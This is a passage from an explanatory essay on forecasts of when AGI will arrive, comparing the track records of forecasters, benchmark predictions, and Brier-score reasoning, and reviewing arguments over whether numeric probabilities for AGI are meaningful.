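The forecasts from Metaculus, the superforecasters and Samotsvety are the most comparable because all three used the same definition, although they date from different years. Davidson estimated the probability of a broadly similar event but deliberately left out most evidence about recent progress. His estimate was 8 percent by 2036, and a forecaster would have to multiply those odds by more than 11 to reach 50 percent. Metaculus gave a 50 percent probability by 2033, even though its definition includes robotics.

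The November forecast for TED-AI differs from the LEAP experts' forecast by much more than definitions can explain. TED-AI has to match top experts, which is a higher standard than LEAP's 90th-percentile professional. Yet the AI Futures forecasters gave it at least 35 percent before 2028, while LEAP's experts implied only about 20 percent for AGI by 2039. LEAP also requires a commercial product and allows for people slowing AI down, but those differences are unlikely to explain a lower probability for a deadline 11 years later. The LEAP experts answered before METR published its assessment, and some may have changed their minds since. Legg's 65 percent for minimal AGI before 2028 matches the top of the AI Futures range, but minimal AGI is far easier to achieve than TED-AI.

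An informal estimate of 10 percent for AGI by the end of 2030 is higher than the base-rate estimates but lower than the Metaculus crowd forecast. For the four years ending in 2030, Laplace's rule gives about 5 percent and Davidson's formula with *N* = 100 gives about 2 percent. The Metaculus forecast had already reached 25 percent for 2029.

| Method | Event | Date of forecast | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
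| Laplace's rule | AGI, however defined, if it does not yet exist | End of 2026 | 12% within ten years |
| Davidson's formula, *N* = 100 | The same | End of 2026 | 6% within ten years |
| Davidson's central estimate | Virtually any cognitive task, as well as any human and at no greater cost | March 2021 | 8% by 2036 |
| Cotra's compute model | AI with at least the impact of the Industrial Revolution | 2020 | 50% by 2050 |
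| AI Futures Model, adjusted by Lifland | All of an AI company's coding | December 2025 | 50% by mid-2032 |
| Kwa's eight-input model | 99% of AI research and development | February 2026 | 50% by late 2032 |
| Lifland and colleagues | All white-collar work, if nobody slows AI down | November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Superforecasters | Metaculus's four conditions, including robotics | 2022 | 25% by 2048 |
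| Samotsvety | The same four conditions | 2023 | 28% by 2030 |
| Metaculus | The same four conditions | February 2026 | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
| Metaculus and Manifold index | A mixture of definitions | December 2025 | 50% by 2030 |

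## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

The methods in the previous section give very different probabilities, and a natural way to choose between forecasters is to compare their past accuracy. Nobody has a track record on AGI itself, but many people have one on nearer-term questions, such as how AI would score on a mathematics test by the end of a given year. Most of these forecasters have underestimated AI progress in recent years, whereas the founders of the field greatly overestimated it.

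### Scoring a forecast of 0.1

The Brier score measures the error in a stated probability. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.1 can receive two scores:

- if the event happens: (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81
- if it does not: (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01

Someone who says 0.5 every time always scores 0.25, which makes a useful comparison.

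A single outcome cannot show whether 0.1 was a good forecast. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a forecast of 0.1 scores 0.81 if AGI arrives by the deadline and 0.01 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 0.2 scores 0.64 and 0.04. The higher forecast therefore scores better if AGI arrives and worse if it doesn't, regardless of which forecaster judged the evidence better. A year without AGI is also weak evidence about which forecast was right, because the forecasters gave that outcome probabilities of 90 and 80 percent, a ratio of only 1.125 to 1.

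Over many questions the better forecaster should come out ahead, but slowly. If such events really happen 10 percent of the time, the average scores are:

- for 0.1: 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09
- for 0.2: 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.04 = 0.10

Luck easily hides a difference of 0.01. Suppose a checker wants to catch forecasters who say 0.1 about events that really happen 20 percent of the time. The checker accepts a 5 percent risk of condemning someone whose 0.1 is correct, and wants an 80 percent chance of catching someone whose 0.1 is too low. The number of forecasts needed is:

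*n* = ((1.645 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / (0.2 − 0.1))² ≈ 69

On the normal curve, 1.645 corresponds to the 5 percent risk and 0.842 to the 80 percent chance. If someone gives about 70 events a probability of 0.1 each, about 7 should happen if 0.1 is correct, and about 14 if the correct figure is 0.2.

The 70 forecasts must also be independent, and forecasts about AI rarely are, because one new model can raise the scores on a dozen tests at once. If the outcomes have an average correlation of just 0.1, then 70 questions are worth about 9 independent ones:

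70 / (1 + 69 × 0.1) ≈ 8.9

Collecting many scorable forecasts about AI takes years. Prieto (2023) reports in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* that Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI in 2019, and that only 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Few people who give an informal probability of AGI have made even ten forecasts that could be scored.

### The 2022 tournament

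The 169 superforecasters and domain experts in the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament also made forecasts about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, whose answers are now known. Four of the results concerned AI's performance on tests, and both groups had thought all four unlikely:

| What AI achieved | Probability from domain experts | Probability from superforecasters |
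|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters gave the four outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, almost exactly an informal 0.1, and all four occurred. If each is treated as a yes-or-no event, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 earned by always answering 0.5. This test is harsh because a benchmark score can take many values, and even a good forecaster may give the actual one a modest probability. The gap between the groups is therefore more informative than either score.

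How strongly this record counts against the superforecasters depends on whether the four outcomes were independent. If they were, the superforecasters' probabilities imply that all four would happen about once in 32,000 tries. But the same advance in language models produced all of them. If the outcomes would nearly always happen together, the chance could be as high as 2.3 percent, the probability of the least likely one. The tournament is good evidence that superforecasters underestimated language models, but much weaker evidence about how they would judge other developments in AI.

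Both the superforecasters and the experts expected green technology to advance faster than it did, so they were not simply cautious about all technology. The median superforecaster predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

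Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate but still did not beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities, which such rules predict well. For AGI, the no-change rule would have been right every year since 1956, but it cannot predict the year in which AGI arrives.

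### Forecasts for 2025

In late 2024 the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast where AI would stand a year later. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe the survey, which 421 people answered between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. Most had heard of it on X or through the website's newsletter, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

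| Measure | Figure given to respondents | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking-competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
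| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect largely because of the survey's timing. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, a model that raised the best score from 2 to 24 percent. That already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher figures, which brought the combined forecast to 40 percent.

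Old data explains some of the misses. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35 percent, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45 percent. Their revenue figure relied on numbers from August 2024, and by December the total was about $6.4 billion. Even from the correct starting point, Epoch AI calculates, respondents who expected revenue to double or triple would have forecast at most $19.2 billion, whereas revenue grew almost fivefold.

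The survey also asked for three probabilities that now have answers, about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave 60 percent for hacking, 65 percent for acting autonomously, and 30 percent for helping to make biological and similar weapons. Epoch AI counts all three as having happened. The average Brier score is then:

(0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.26

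This score is slightly worse than answering 0.5 to every question would earn. But in May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues had written that the weapons question could not be resolved, because OpenAI had replaced its rating system. Leaving that question out improves the score to 0.14. With so few questions, one decision about resolution determines whether the respondents look skilled.

Epoch AI also compared people who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. The first group tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance. A year of results therefore gave almost no reason to prefer either group's dates for HLMI.

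### LEAP's forecasts

Forecasters on the LEAP panel underestimated progress by more. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. He reports that he was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents, whose views on AI were much more extreme, had made a more accurate forecast months earlier.

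The result was similar for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems to be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The test's problems change over time, so a later set could produce lower scores, but that probably doesn't explain an error as large as about five years.

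In the spring of 2026, LEAP's panelists forecast METR's 80 percent time horizon. The longest measured so far was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The time horizon had roughly doubled in under three weeks, which the panelists had expected to take about eight months. Todd had forecast about 6 hours, and by October he thought his forecast was on track.

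### Todd's review

In his October 2026 review of the previous 18 months, Todd found that almost everyone had underestimated the pace of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were mostly the only group to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they promised in six months took six to 18 months.

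He also graded his own forecasts. Three of the five formal ones fell within his range, and the other two were much too slow. He gives two reasons. First, AI had started to improve faster in 2024, but he could not tell whether this would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new. Second, he had misread how benchmark scores grow. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20, but he had treated it more like a rise from 10 to 12.

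The review also covers revenue forecasts. Superforecasters expected the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd puts it at $100 billion by July. Fortune (2026), in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*, has since put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year, roughly unchanged in two months. Adding about $65 billion for Anthropic gives a total of about $115 billion, which is above the superforecasters' figure but only about half of Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies. Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

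Mathematics produced the largest errors. Todd had given AI a 7 percent chance of solving a famous open problem by December 2027. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, which gives his forecast a Brier score of 0.86. The constant yearly rate used earlier converts the AI Impacts respondents' median date of about 2054, given in December 2024, into a probability:

1 − 0.5^(1.75/29.5) ≈ 0.04

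If the chance of success was spread evenly over the years, the median researcher's date implied roughly a 4 percent chance that AI would succeed by September 2026. The true figure could have been lower, since anyone who thought the problem needed a distant breakthrough would have put less of the chance in the first two years.

The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP) came closer, giving a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Once the organisers accept the result, that forecast will score 0.16, and the quarter of experts who gave 30 percent or less will score 0.49 or worse.

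Later news has made the older forecasts look worse. In November 2025, 21 forecasters on Metaculus expected the Riemann hypothesis, then probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, to be solved in December 2059. AI helped prove it in November 2026. The same forecasters gave May 2052 for the Yang–Mills problem, which has two parts. OpenAI released an AI proof of one part in October 2026, but the other, the "mass gap", was still open in late November, according to Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

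Todd names Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw this. When Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy".

### Grading *AI 2027*

Unlike most forecasts, the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded it by dividing the actual pace of each measure by the predicted pace, so 0.5 means that a measure moved half as fast as predicted. The scenario predicted that OpenAI's market value would reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. It took about six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue, however, was slightly ahead of schedule.

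Their overall figure of 65 percent depends on how they combined the results. They grouped related predictions into categories, and different ways of averaging the categories gave 58 to 66 percent. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this a worse indicator. They were judging their own work and, to their credit, chose the less flattering method.

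The scenario placed superintelligence at the end of 2027, about 32 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, those 32 months become 49, which moves the date to mid-2029. The preliminary revision to 75 percent in July 2026 would bring it forward to late 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. By November, as the previous section described, one measure of how much AI was speeding up research was ahead of the scenario.

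It can be unclear which prediction to measure progress against. The graph of coding time horizons published with *AI 2027* contained an error. Progress was at 66 percent of the pace predicted by the curve in that graph, but at 104 percent of the pace predicted by a typical curve from the model, which the graph was meant to show. Readers in 2025 saw only the faster curve, so 66 percent is the fairer measure of the public forecast.

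The political forecasts in *AI 2027* did less well than its technical ones. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, points out that *AI 2027* had China centralising its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. Nardo finds the same pattern in Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, *What 2026 Looks Like*. Kokotajlo correctly described chatbots that would write notes to themselves while reasoning and then develop into agents, but he wrongly predicted a surge in AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines.

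### Predictions that came too early

People who predicted human-level AI itself have a much worse record. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists the best-known cases. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and 61 years later they still can't. Marvin Minsky, another founder, predicted in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years.

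The mathematician I. J. Good was more careful than Simon. In 1965 he called it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the 20th century. If he meant 60 percent, his Brier score is 0.36, compared with 1 for someone who was certain, so his error counts against him less than Simon's does.

A list of failed predictions doesn't show how often predictions fail. For *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected a broader set of 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when the prediction was made. That is soon enough to interest people, but most forecasters' careers would end before they could be proved wrong. The paper also reported that experts' predictions were much like everyone else's, but AI Impacts later traced this finding to a spreadsheet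 error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

The historical record is also lopsided for a reason unrelated to forecasters' skill. A prediction of AGI by 1985 failed in 1985, but a prediction of AGI in 2085 cannot be shown to be too late until AGI arrives. Until then, every settled prediction of AGI's date is one that was too early, even if most people expect AGI later than it will come. Similarly, the 2054 date for mathematics did not look too late until September 2026.

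Recent predictions by company leaders have also missed their deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers 11 prominent predictions. Five had been settled by September 4, 2026, and only one of those had come true. Musk said that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei said that it would be writing 90 percent of code that year, and Sam Altman said that AI agents would join the workforce. The fourth failed prediction was by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years. The successful prediction, an Olympiad gold medal by 2025, came from a bet by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which shows only that he thought it more likely than his opponent did.

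A success rate of one in five seems to contradict Todd's view that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Part of the difference is that the Ledger scores a prediction that comes true a year late as a complete miss, while Todd counts it as a delay. For example, *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Amodei's own company passed his predicted figure in September 2026, although software developers in general may still be well short of it.

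The Ledger's anonymous editors also made some debatable choices. They marked Hinton wrong because the number of American radiologists grew by 17 percent between 2014 and 2023, but his claim was about accuracy as well as jobs. They marked Altman wrong about agents in 2025, but Lifland and Kokotajlo had made a similar prediction, that coding AIs would work more like employees that year, and judged it fairly accurate. Five famous claims are far too few to measure anyone's reliability. Musk's claim is the most relevant to his 10 percent estimate for Grok 5 because it was also about general ability, and it missed by a wide margin.

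### From benchmarks to AGI

Forecasters who underestimated progress on benchmarks may also be expecting AGI too late. The argument is strongest for those who predicted a late date because they expected slow technical progress. For example, forecasters who expected AI to struggle with research-level mathematics until the 2050s, and partly for that reason expected AGI even later, no longer have that reason and should move their AGI date earlier.

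How far forecasters should move their AGI date after an unexpectedly early benchmark result depends on what they think remains to be done. For example, a forecaster in 2025 might have expected AI to need five years to master very hard mathematics problems and another 15 years to reach AGI, in 2045. The mathematics took only about one year. If the remaining work still takes 15 years, AGI arrives in 2041. If it also goes five times as fast as expected, it takes three years, and AGI arrives in 2029. The 12-year difference comes entirely from an assumption about the remaining work, which the benchmark does not test.

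Epoch AI gives the example of two forecasters who disagree less about how fast benchmark scores will rise than about how much a high score means. Eli Lifland expects AGI fairly soon, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. RE-Bench, for example, consists of tidy research problems with quick feedback, while real AI research involves huge programs and many tasks at once. In 2025, AI's score on RE-Bench passed 1, the level of an expert's reference solution, but human researchers were still needed. Erdil could therefore have predicted every score correctly and still expected AGI to be decades away.

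Forecasters who share a track record can still disagree. Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote and graded *AI 2027* together and use the same model. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. Kokotajlo was 90 percent confident that it would arrive by 2030, and Lifland was 90 percent confident that it would arrive by 2070, as Lifland and colleagues report.

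The Forecasting Research Institute also found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy in the 2022 tournament and their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. Readers therefore cannot settle a dispute about those risks by checking who did best on the 38 short-run questions. With so few questions and such small differences in skill, though, the analysis could have missed a real but modest correlation.

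The skill most likely to carry over to forecasting AGI is extending a trend and taking the result seriously even when it seems absurd. This worked for FrontierMath and time horizons, where forecasters had a series of measurements to extend, and it should also work for the technical parts of AGI that researchers can measure. It helps less with laws, wars, public opposition and spending, which Nardo expects to shape AI's future more and more. Forecasters can avoid that difficulty by assuming nobody slows AI down, but not when they forecast AGI as LEAP defines it, because LEAP requires the system to be on sale.

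The tournament included one question about AGI itself, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that it exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. If he does, superforecasters will score 0.98 and experts 0.83, where lower is better. If he does not, both groups will score below 0.01, with superforecasters ahead by 0.008.

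## Is a rough number better than no number?

Some researchers think that putting a probability on the arrival of AGI does more harm than good, because nobody has a track record on AGI and a number makes a guess look like a measurement. Others reply that people already have beliefs about AGI and that a number expresses them more clearly than words do. Much of this debate is about human extinction rather than the arrival of AGI, and some of the arguments are weaker when applied to AGI's arrival.

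### No reference class, theory or track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there is no such reference class for extinction through AI. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but Narayanan and Kapoor think these provide no evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

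A reliable theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Researchers estimate the risk from large asteroids by extrapolating from thousands of small impacts, and use physics to work out how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence therefore depend on the forecaster's own judgement, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record.

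Narayanan and Kapoor argue that even a very long forecasting record could not show who judges tiny risks well. They imagine a perfect forecaster and a rival who is just as good but never gives a probability below 1 percent. The rival would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet it would take about a trillion questions to be 95 percent sure that the perfect forecaster would get the better Brier score.

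The number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which makes the difference between them hard to tell from luck. If they answered the same questions, about 8/*ε*² questions would be enough, where *ε* is the lowest probability the rival ever gives. A minimum of 1 percent would require about 80,000 questions, still far more than any tournament has, but a minimum of 10 percent would require only about 800. The argument is therefore much stronger against estimates of very small risks than against a figure such as 0.1.

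Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones, because forecasters can build a track record on them. They object that AGI forecasts use definitions that are too weak. In 2024, more than 1,300 forecasters on Metaculus together gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

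Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to companies or academics using estimates of extinction risk, but they think a state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject. Molly Hickman, who worked for Metaculus, disagreed in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), arguing that probabilities for such events can be useful to policymakers. A reader of the original essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary.

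### Yudkowsky's objection to trading numbers

Eliezer Yudkowsky is known for warning that AI could kill everyone, but he dislikes asking people for their "p(doom)", their probability of such a catastrophe. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces his objections. The chance of doom depends on what people do about AI, which the question leaves out. People who give the same number may expect AI to develop in very different ways. Forcing an intuition into a number may distort it, and most people have no training in calibration. He also thinks the number has become a badge of identity, "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think calmly about the facts.

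Yudkowsky would rather ask what minimum policy would prevent extinction. Readers of the post found that question unclear too, because he does not specify whose policy or how much risk may remain.

His five objections are about extinction, but he is even harsher about forecasts of when AGI will arrive. He writes that he spent two decades telling people to stop trading "insane made-up 'AI timelines'" at parties. Most of his objections also apply to estimates of the probability of AGI, which vary with whether they allow for a pause in development. One reader defended timelines as more useful than p(doom) because they are more directly relevant to deciding what to do now.

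### A number as a figure of speech

In an older LessWrong comment, a user argued that there are only two ways to attach a probability to any belief that people reach by common sense. One is to translate a feeling of confidence into a number, which is only a figure of speech and adds nothing to "fairly likely". The other is to calculate the probability, but if the person did not reach the belief through that calculation, the result does not measure their confidence in it.

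After others objected, the commenter partly conceded and described a conversation in which a number would help. Someone says a project will probably fail. A colleague asks if that means 90 percent, and the first person answers, "more like 80". The colleague has learned something that "probably" did not convey. The commenter still thought such numbers were metaphors and that nobody should use them in calculations.

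If that is right, an earlier section was wrong to convert 10 percent by 2030 into 47 percent by 2050. But calculation can at least expose contradictions. Someone who gives AGI a 10 percent chance by 2030 and a 5 percent chance by 2040 has made an error, which would have gone unnoticed if they had said "unlikely" both times. The commenter replied to a similar point that consistent numbers can all be wrong. Anyone can guess an asteroid's radius and density and then calculate a mass that fits them.

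### Alexander's defence

*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, by the blogger Scott Alexander, starts by observing that nobody minds when an expert calls a human landing on Mars by 2050 unlikely. But "unlikely" could mean a 5 percent chance or a 25 percent chance, and a space agency might plan differently for each.

The Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 shows the harm vague words can do. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that US military chiefs privately gave the plan about a 30 percent chance of success. But they told President Kennedy in writing only that it had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

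Critics say that a number implies knowledge the speaker doesn't have. Alexander replies that a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not the amount of evidence behind it. Someone would give a fair coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and would say the same of a coin they suspect is biased if they don't know which way. They would also give "heads" a 50 percent chance in an unfamiliar process with two outcomes that a stranger has secretly labelled "heads" and "tails". Listeners can ask the speaker how much evidence they have.

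Alexander also points to the forecasting group Samotsvety. Events it gives a 17 percent chance happen about 17 percent of the time. An oil trader who used its figure for the chance of a president's impeachment would do better in the long run than one who always added five percentage points to it. Alexander sees no reason not to call such a number the chance of the event.

This is good evidence that people can give useful probabilities for one-off events. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether such probabilities make sense. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) notes that John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes were sceptical, while others reply that every event is unique in some way. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with Alexander in principle, and doubt only that anyone has enough evidence to estimate the risk of extinction.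 Alexander accepts that people should be less confident in their probabilities about AI than in those about elections or Mars.

He is less convincing when he writes that someone with no knowledge of whether AI could destroy the world should say 50 percent, because ignorance doesn't lead to any particular number. Someone who knew nothing about AGI could not give it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2030 and also by 2050, because that would imply that it certainly won't arrive in between.

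### How much accuracy rounding costs

Friedman and colleagues tested whether fine distinctions between probabilities contain information. They used data from the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers forecast world events in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. One question was whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The data covered 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015.

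The researchers divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into equal categories, replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its category, and recalculated the Brier scores. With two categories, a forecast of 10 percent becomes 25 percent. If such events happen 10 percent of the time, the average score worsens by 25 percent, from 0.09 to 0.1125. With seven categories, the forecast becomes about 7 percent and the score worsens by less than 1 percent.

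The average losses in the real data were as follows:

| Forecasters | Seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| All forecasters | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Trained, working in teams | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Superforecasters' losses are so large partly because their original errors were tiny, which makes even a small extra error proportionally large. A few questions also raise their average losses. Their median loss with seven categories was about 10 percent.

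For most people, seven well-defined categories were nearly as good as exact percentages, while "likely" and "unlikely" alone were much worse. For the average superforecaster, rounding caused a detectable loss of accuracy until there were about 11 categories, each roughly nine percentage points wide. This supports distinguishing 10 percent from 20 percent, but not 10 from 11, although rounding could still cause a loss too small to detect.

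The results are less encouraging for low probabilities such as 0.1. When Friedman and colleagues rounded all forecasts between 0 and 14 percent to a single value, the average score across all forecasters became 3.4 percent worse, but the score on the median question improved slightly. Superforecasters still lost a great deal of accuracy. An ordinary person's choice of 10 percent over 3 percent may therefore contain little information.

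People who had received about an hour of training in thinking about probability could make finer distinctions than those who had not, while education and skill with numbers made no detectable difference. This partly answers Yudkowsky's objection that most people lack training, since a short course is easy to provide.

The study is only a partial guide to forecasts of AGI. On average, participants made their forecasts 76 days before a question closed, and Friedman and colleagues warn that they cannot tell from their data whether precision helps in forecasts made several years ahead. Participants also learned how their questions turned out, feedback that nobody has on AGI. The researchers compared exact numbers with rounded numbers, so they did not directly test whether people forecast better with numbers than with words.

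Rounding discards information in AGI forecasts as it does in others, so people who know something about AGI convey less of it if they say only "unlikely". The study cannot show how much they know. Well-informed forecasters of AGI differ by tens of percentage points, so the difference between 10 and 12 percent probably means very little, though the differences between 1, 10 and 50 percent probably do mean something.

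### Ranges and resilience

Some people prefer to give a range, such as "between 5 and 20 percent by 2030". The LessWrong post about Yudkowsky's objections recommends this for most people, because a range is clearer than words and less precise than a single number. But listeners can interpret a range in several ways. The speaker may mean that with more thought they would probably settle on a figure in that range. Or they may mean that they would buy a ticket that pays one dollar if AGI arrives by 2030 for less than 5 cents and sell one for more than 20, but would not trade at prices in between.

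A range is also hard to act on. Someone who considers 5 percent and 20 percent equally good estimates has an overall probability of 12.5 percent, which is the number they need to make a decision.

Another approach is to give a single figure and say how easily new evidence would change it, a property called resilience. For example, someone might say, "10 percent by 2030, but a week of study could easily take me to 5 or 20."

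Resilience matters because two people can both say 0.1 for very different reasons. Suppose Ana and Ben both give AGI a 10 percent chance by 2030. They also agree that there is a 20 percent chance that researchers will show next year that AI can learn a new job as people do. Ben thinks everything depends on this result. He would raise his probability to 50 percent if the researchers succeed and lower it to zero if they fail. Ana has weighed dozens of other considerations and would move only to 12 percent or 9.5 percent:

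- Ben: 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.10
- Ana: 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.095 = 0.10

Today they should accept the same bets on AGI, but in a year they will disagree sharply whatever the researchers find. Yudkowsky is right that the shared number hides this difference. Alexander would let the listener ask about it, which works in conversation but not for thousands of people reading a post.

### Scenarios instead of point estimates

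In a RAND review, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use AGI forecasts to structure scenarios rather than to optimise policy for a single estimate. Military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and governments could likewise plan for AGI arriving early, late or by an unexpected route. They could start with measures that would help in every scenario, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend policies on extinction risk that make sense across a range of estimates.

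A planner with a limited budget must still decide which scenarios to fund. Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing those that are plausible and consequential and that require preparation, but calling a scenario "plausible" is itself a rough judgement of probability. They also warn that money spent on speculative scenarios cannot go to present problems, and that the fear of catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending.

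Suppose a programme costs $15 million and would prevent $100 million of losses if AGI arrived by 2030. It is worth funding if the probability of AGI by then is above 15 percent. A planner therefore needs to know whether the probability is closer to 10 or 30 percent, but not whether it is 10 or 12.

Resilience affects the decision too. If the planner shares Ana's view, next year's result cannot raise the probability above 15 percent, so the planner has no reason to wait for it. If the planner shares Ben's view, a success would raise the probability to 50 percent and make the programme worth 0.5 × $100 million − $15 million = $35 million. With a 20 percent chance of that success, the option to wait is worth about $7 million, if the programme would still work a year later.

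Sarma and colleagues recommend agreeing in advance on signs that should make planners reconsider. One is AI completing several-week software projects without help, and another is AI automating more than half of AI research. The second is hard to measure, as Cotra and Kwa's conflicting estimates showed.

The RAND researchers also want forecasts that show how AGI's arrival would change under different policies. A government can learn little about what its actions would achieve from a 20 percent chance alone. Yudkowsky makes a similar demand for probabilities that depend on what people do.

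### Disagreements about facts and about listeners

Critics and defenders disagree partly about facts, including how much anyone knows about AGI's arrival and whether skill at short-term forecasting carries over to questions that take decades to settle. Researchers could learn more by scoring forecasts of AI milestones over ten years or longer.

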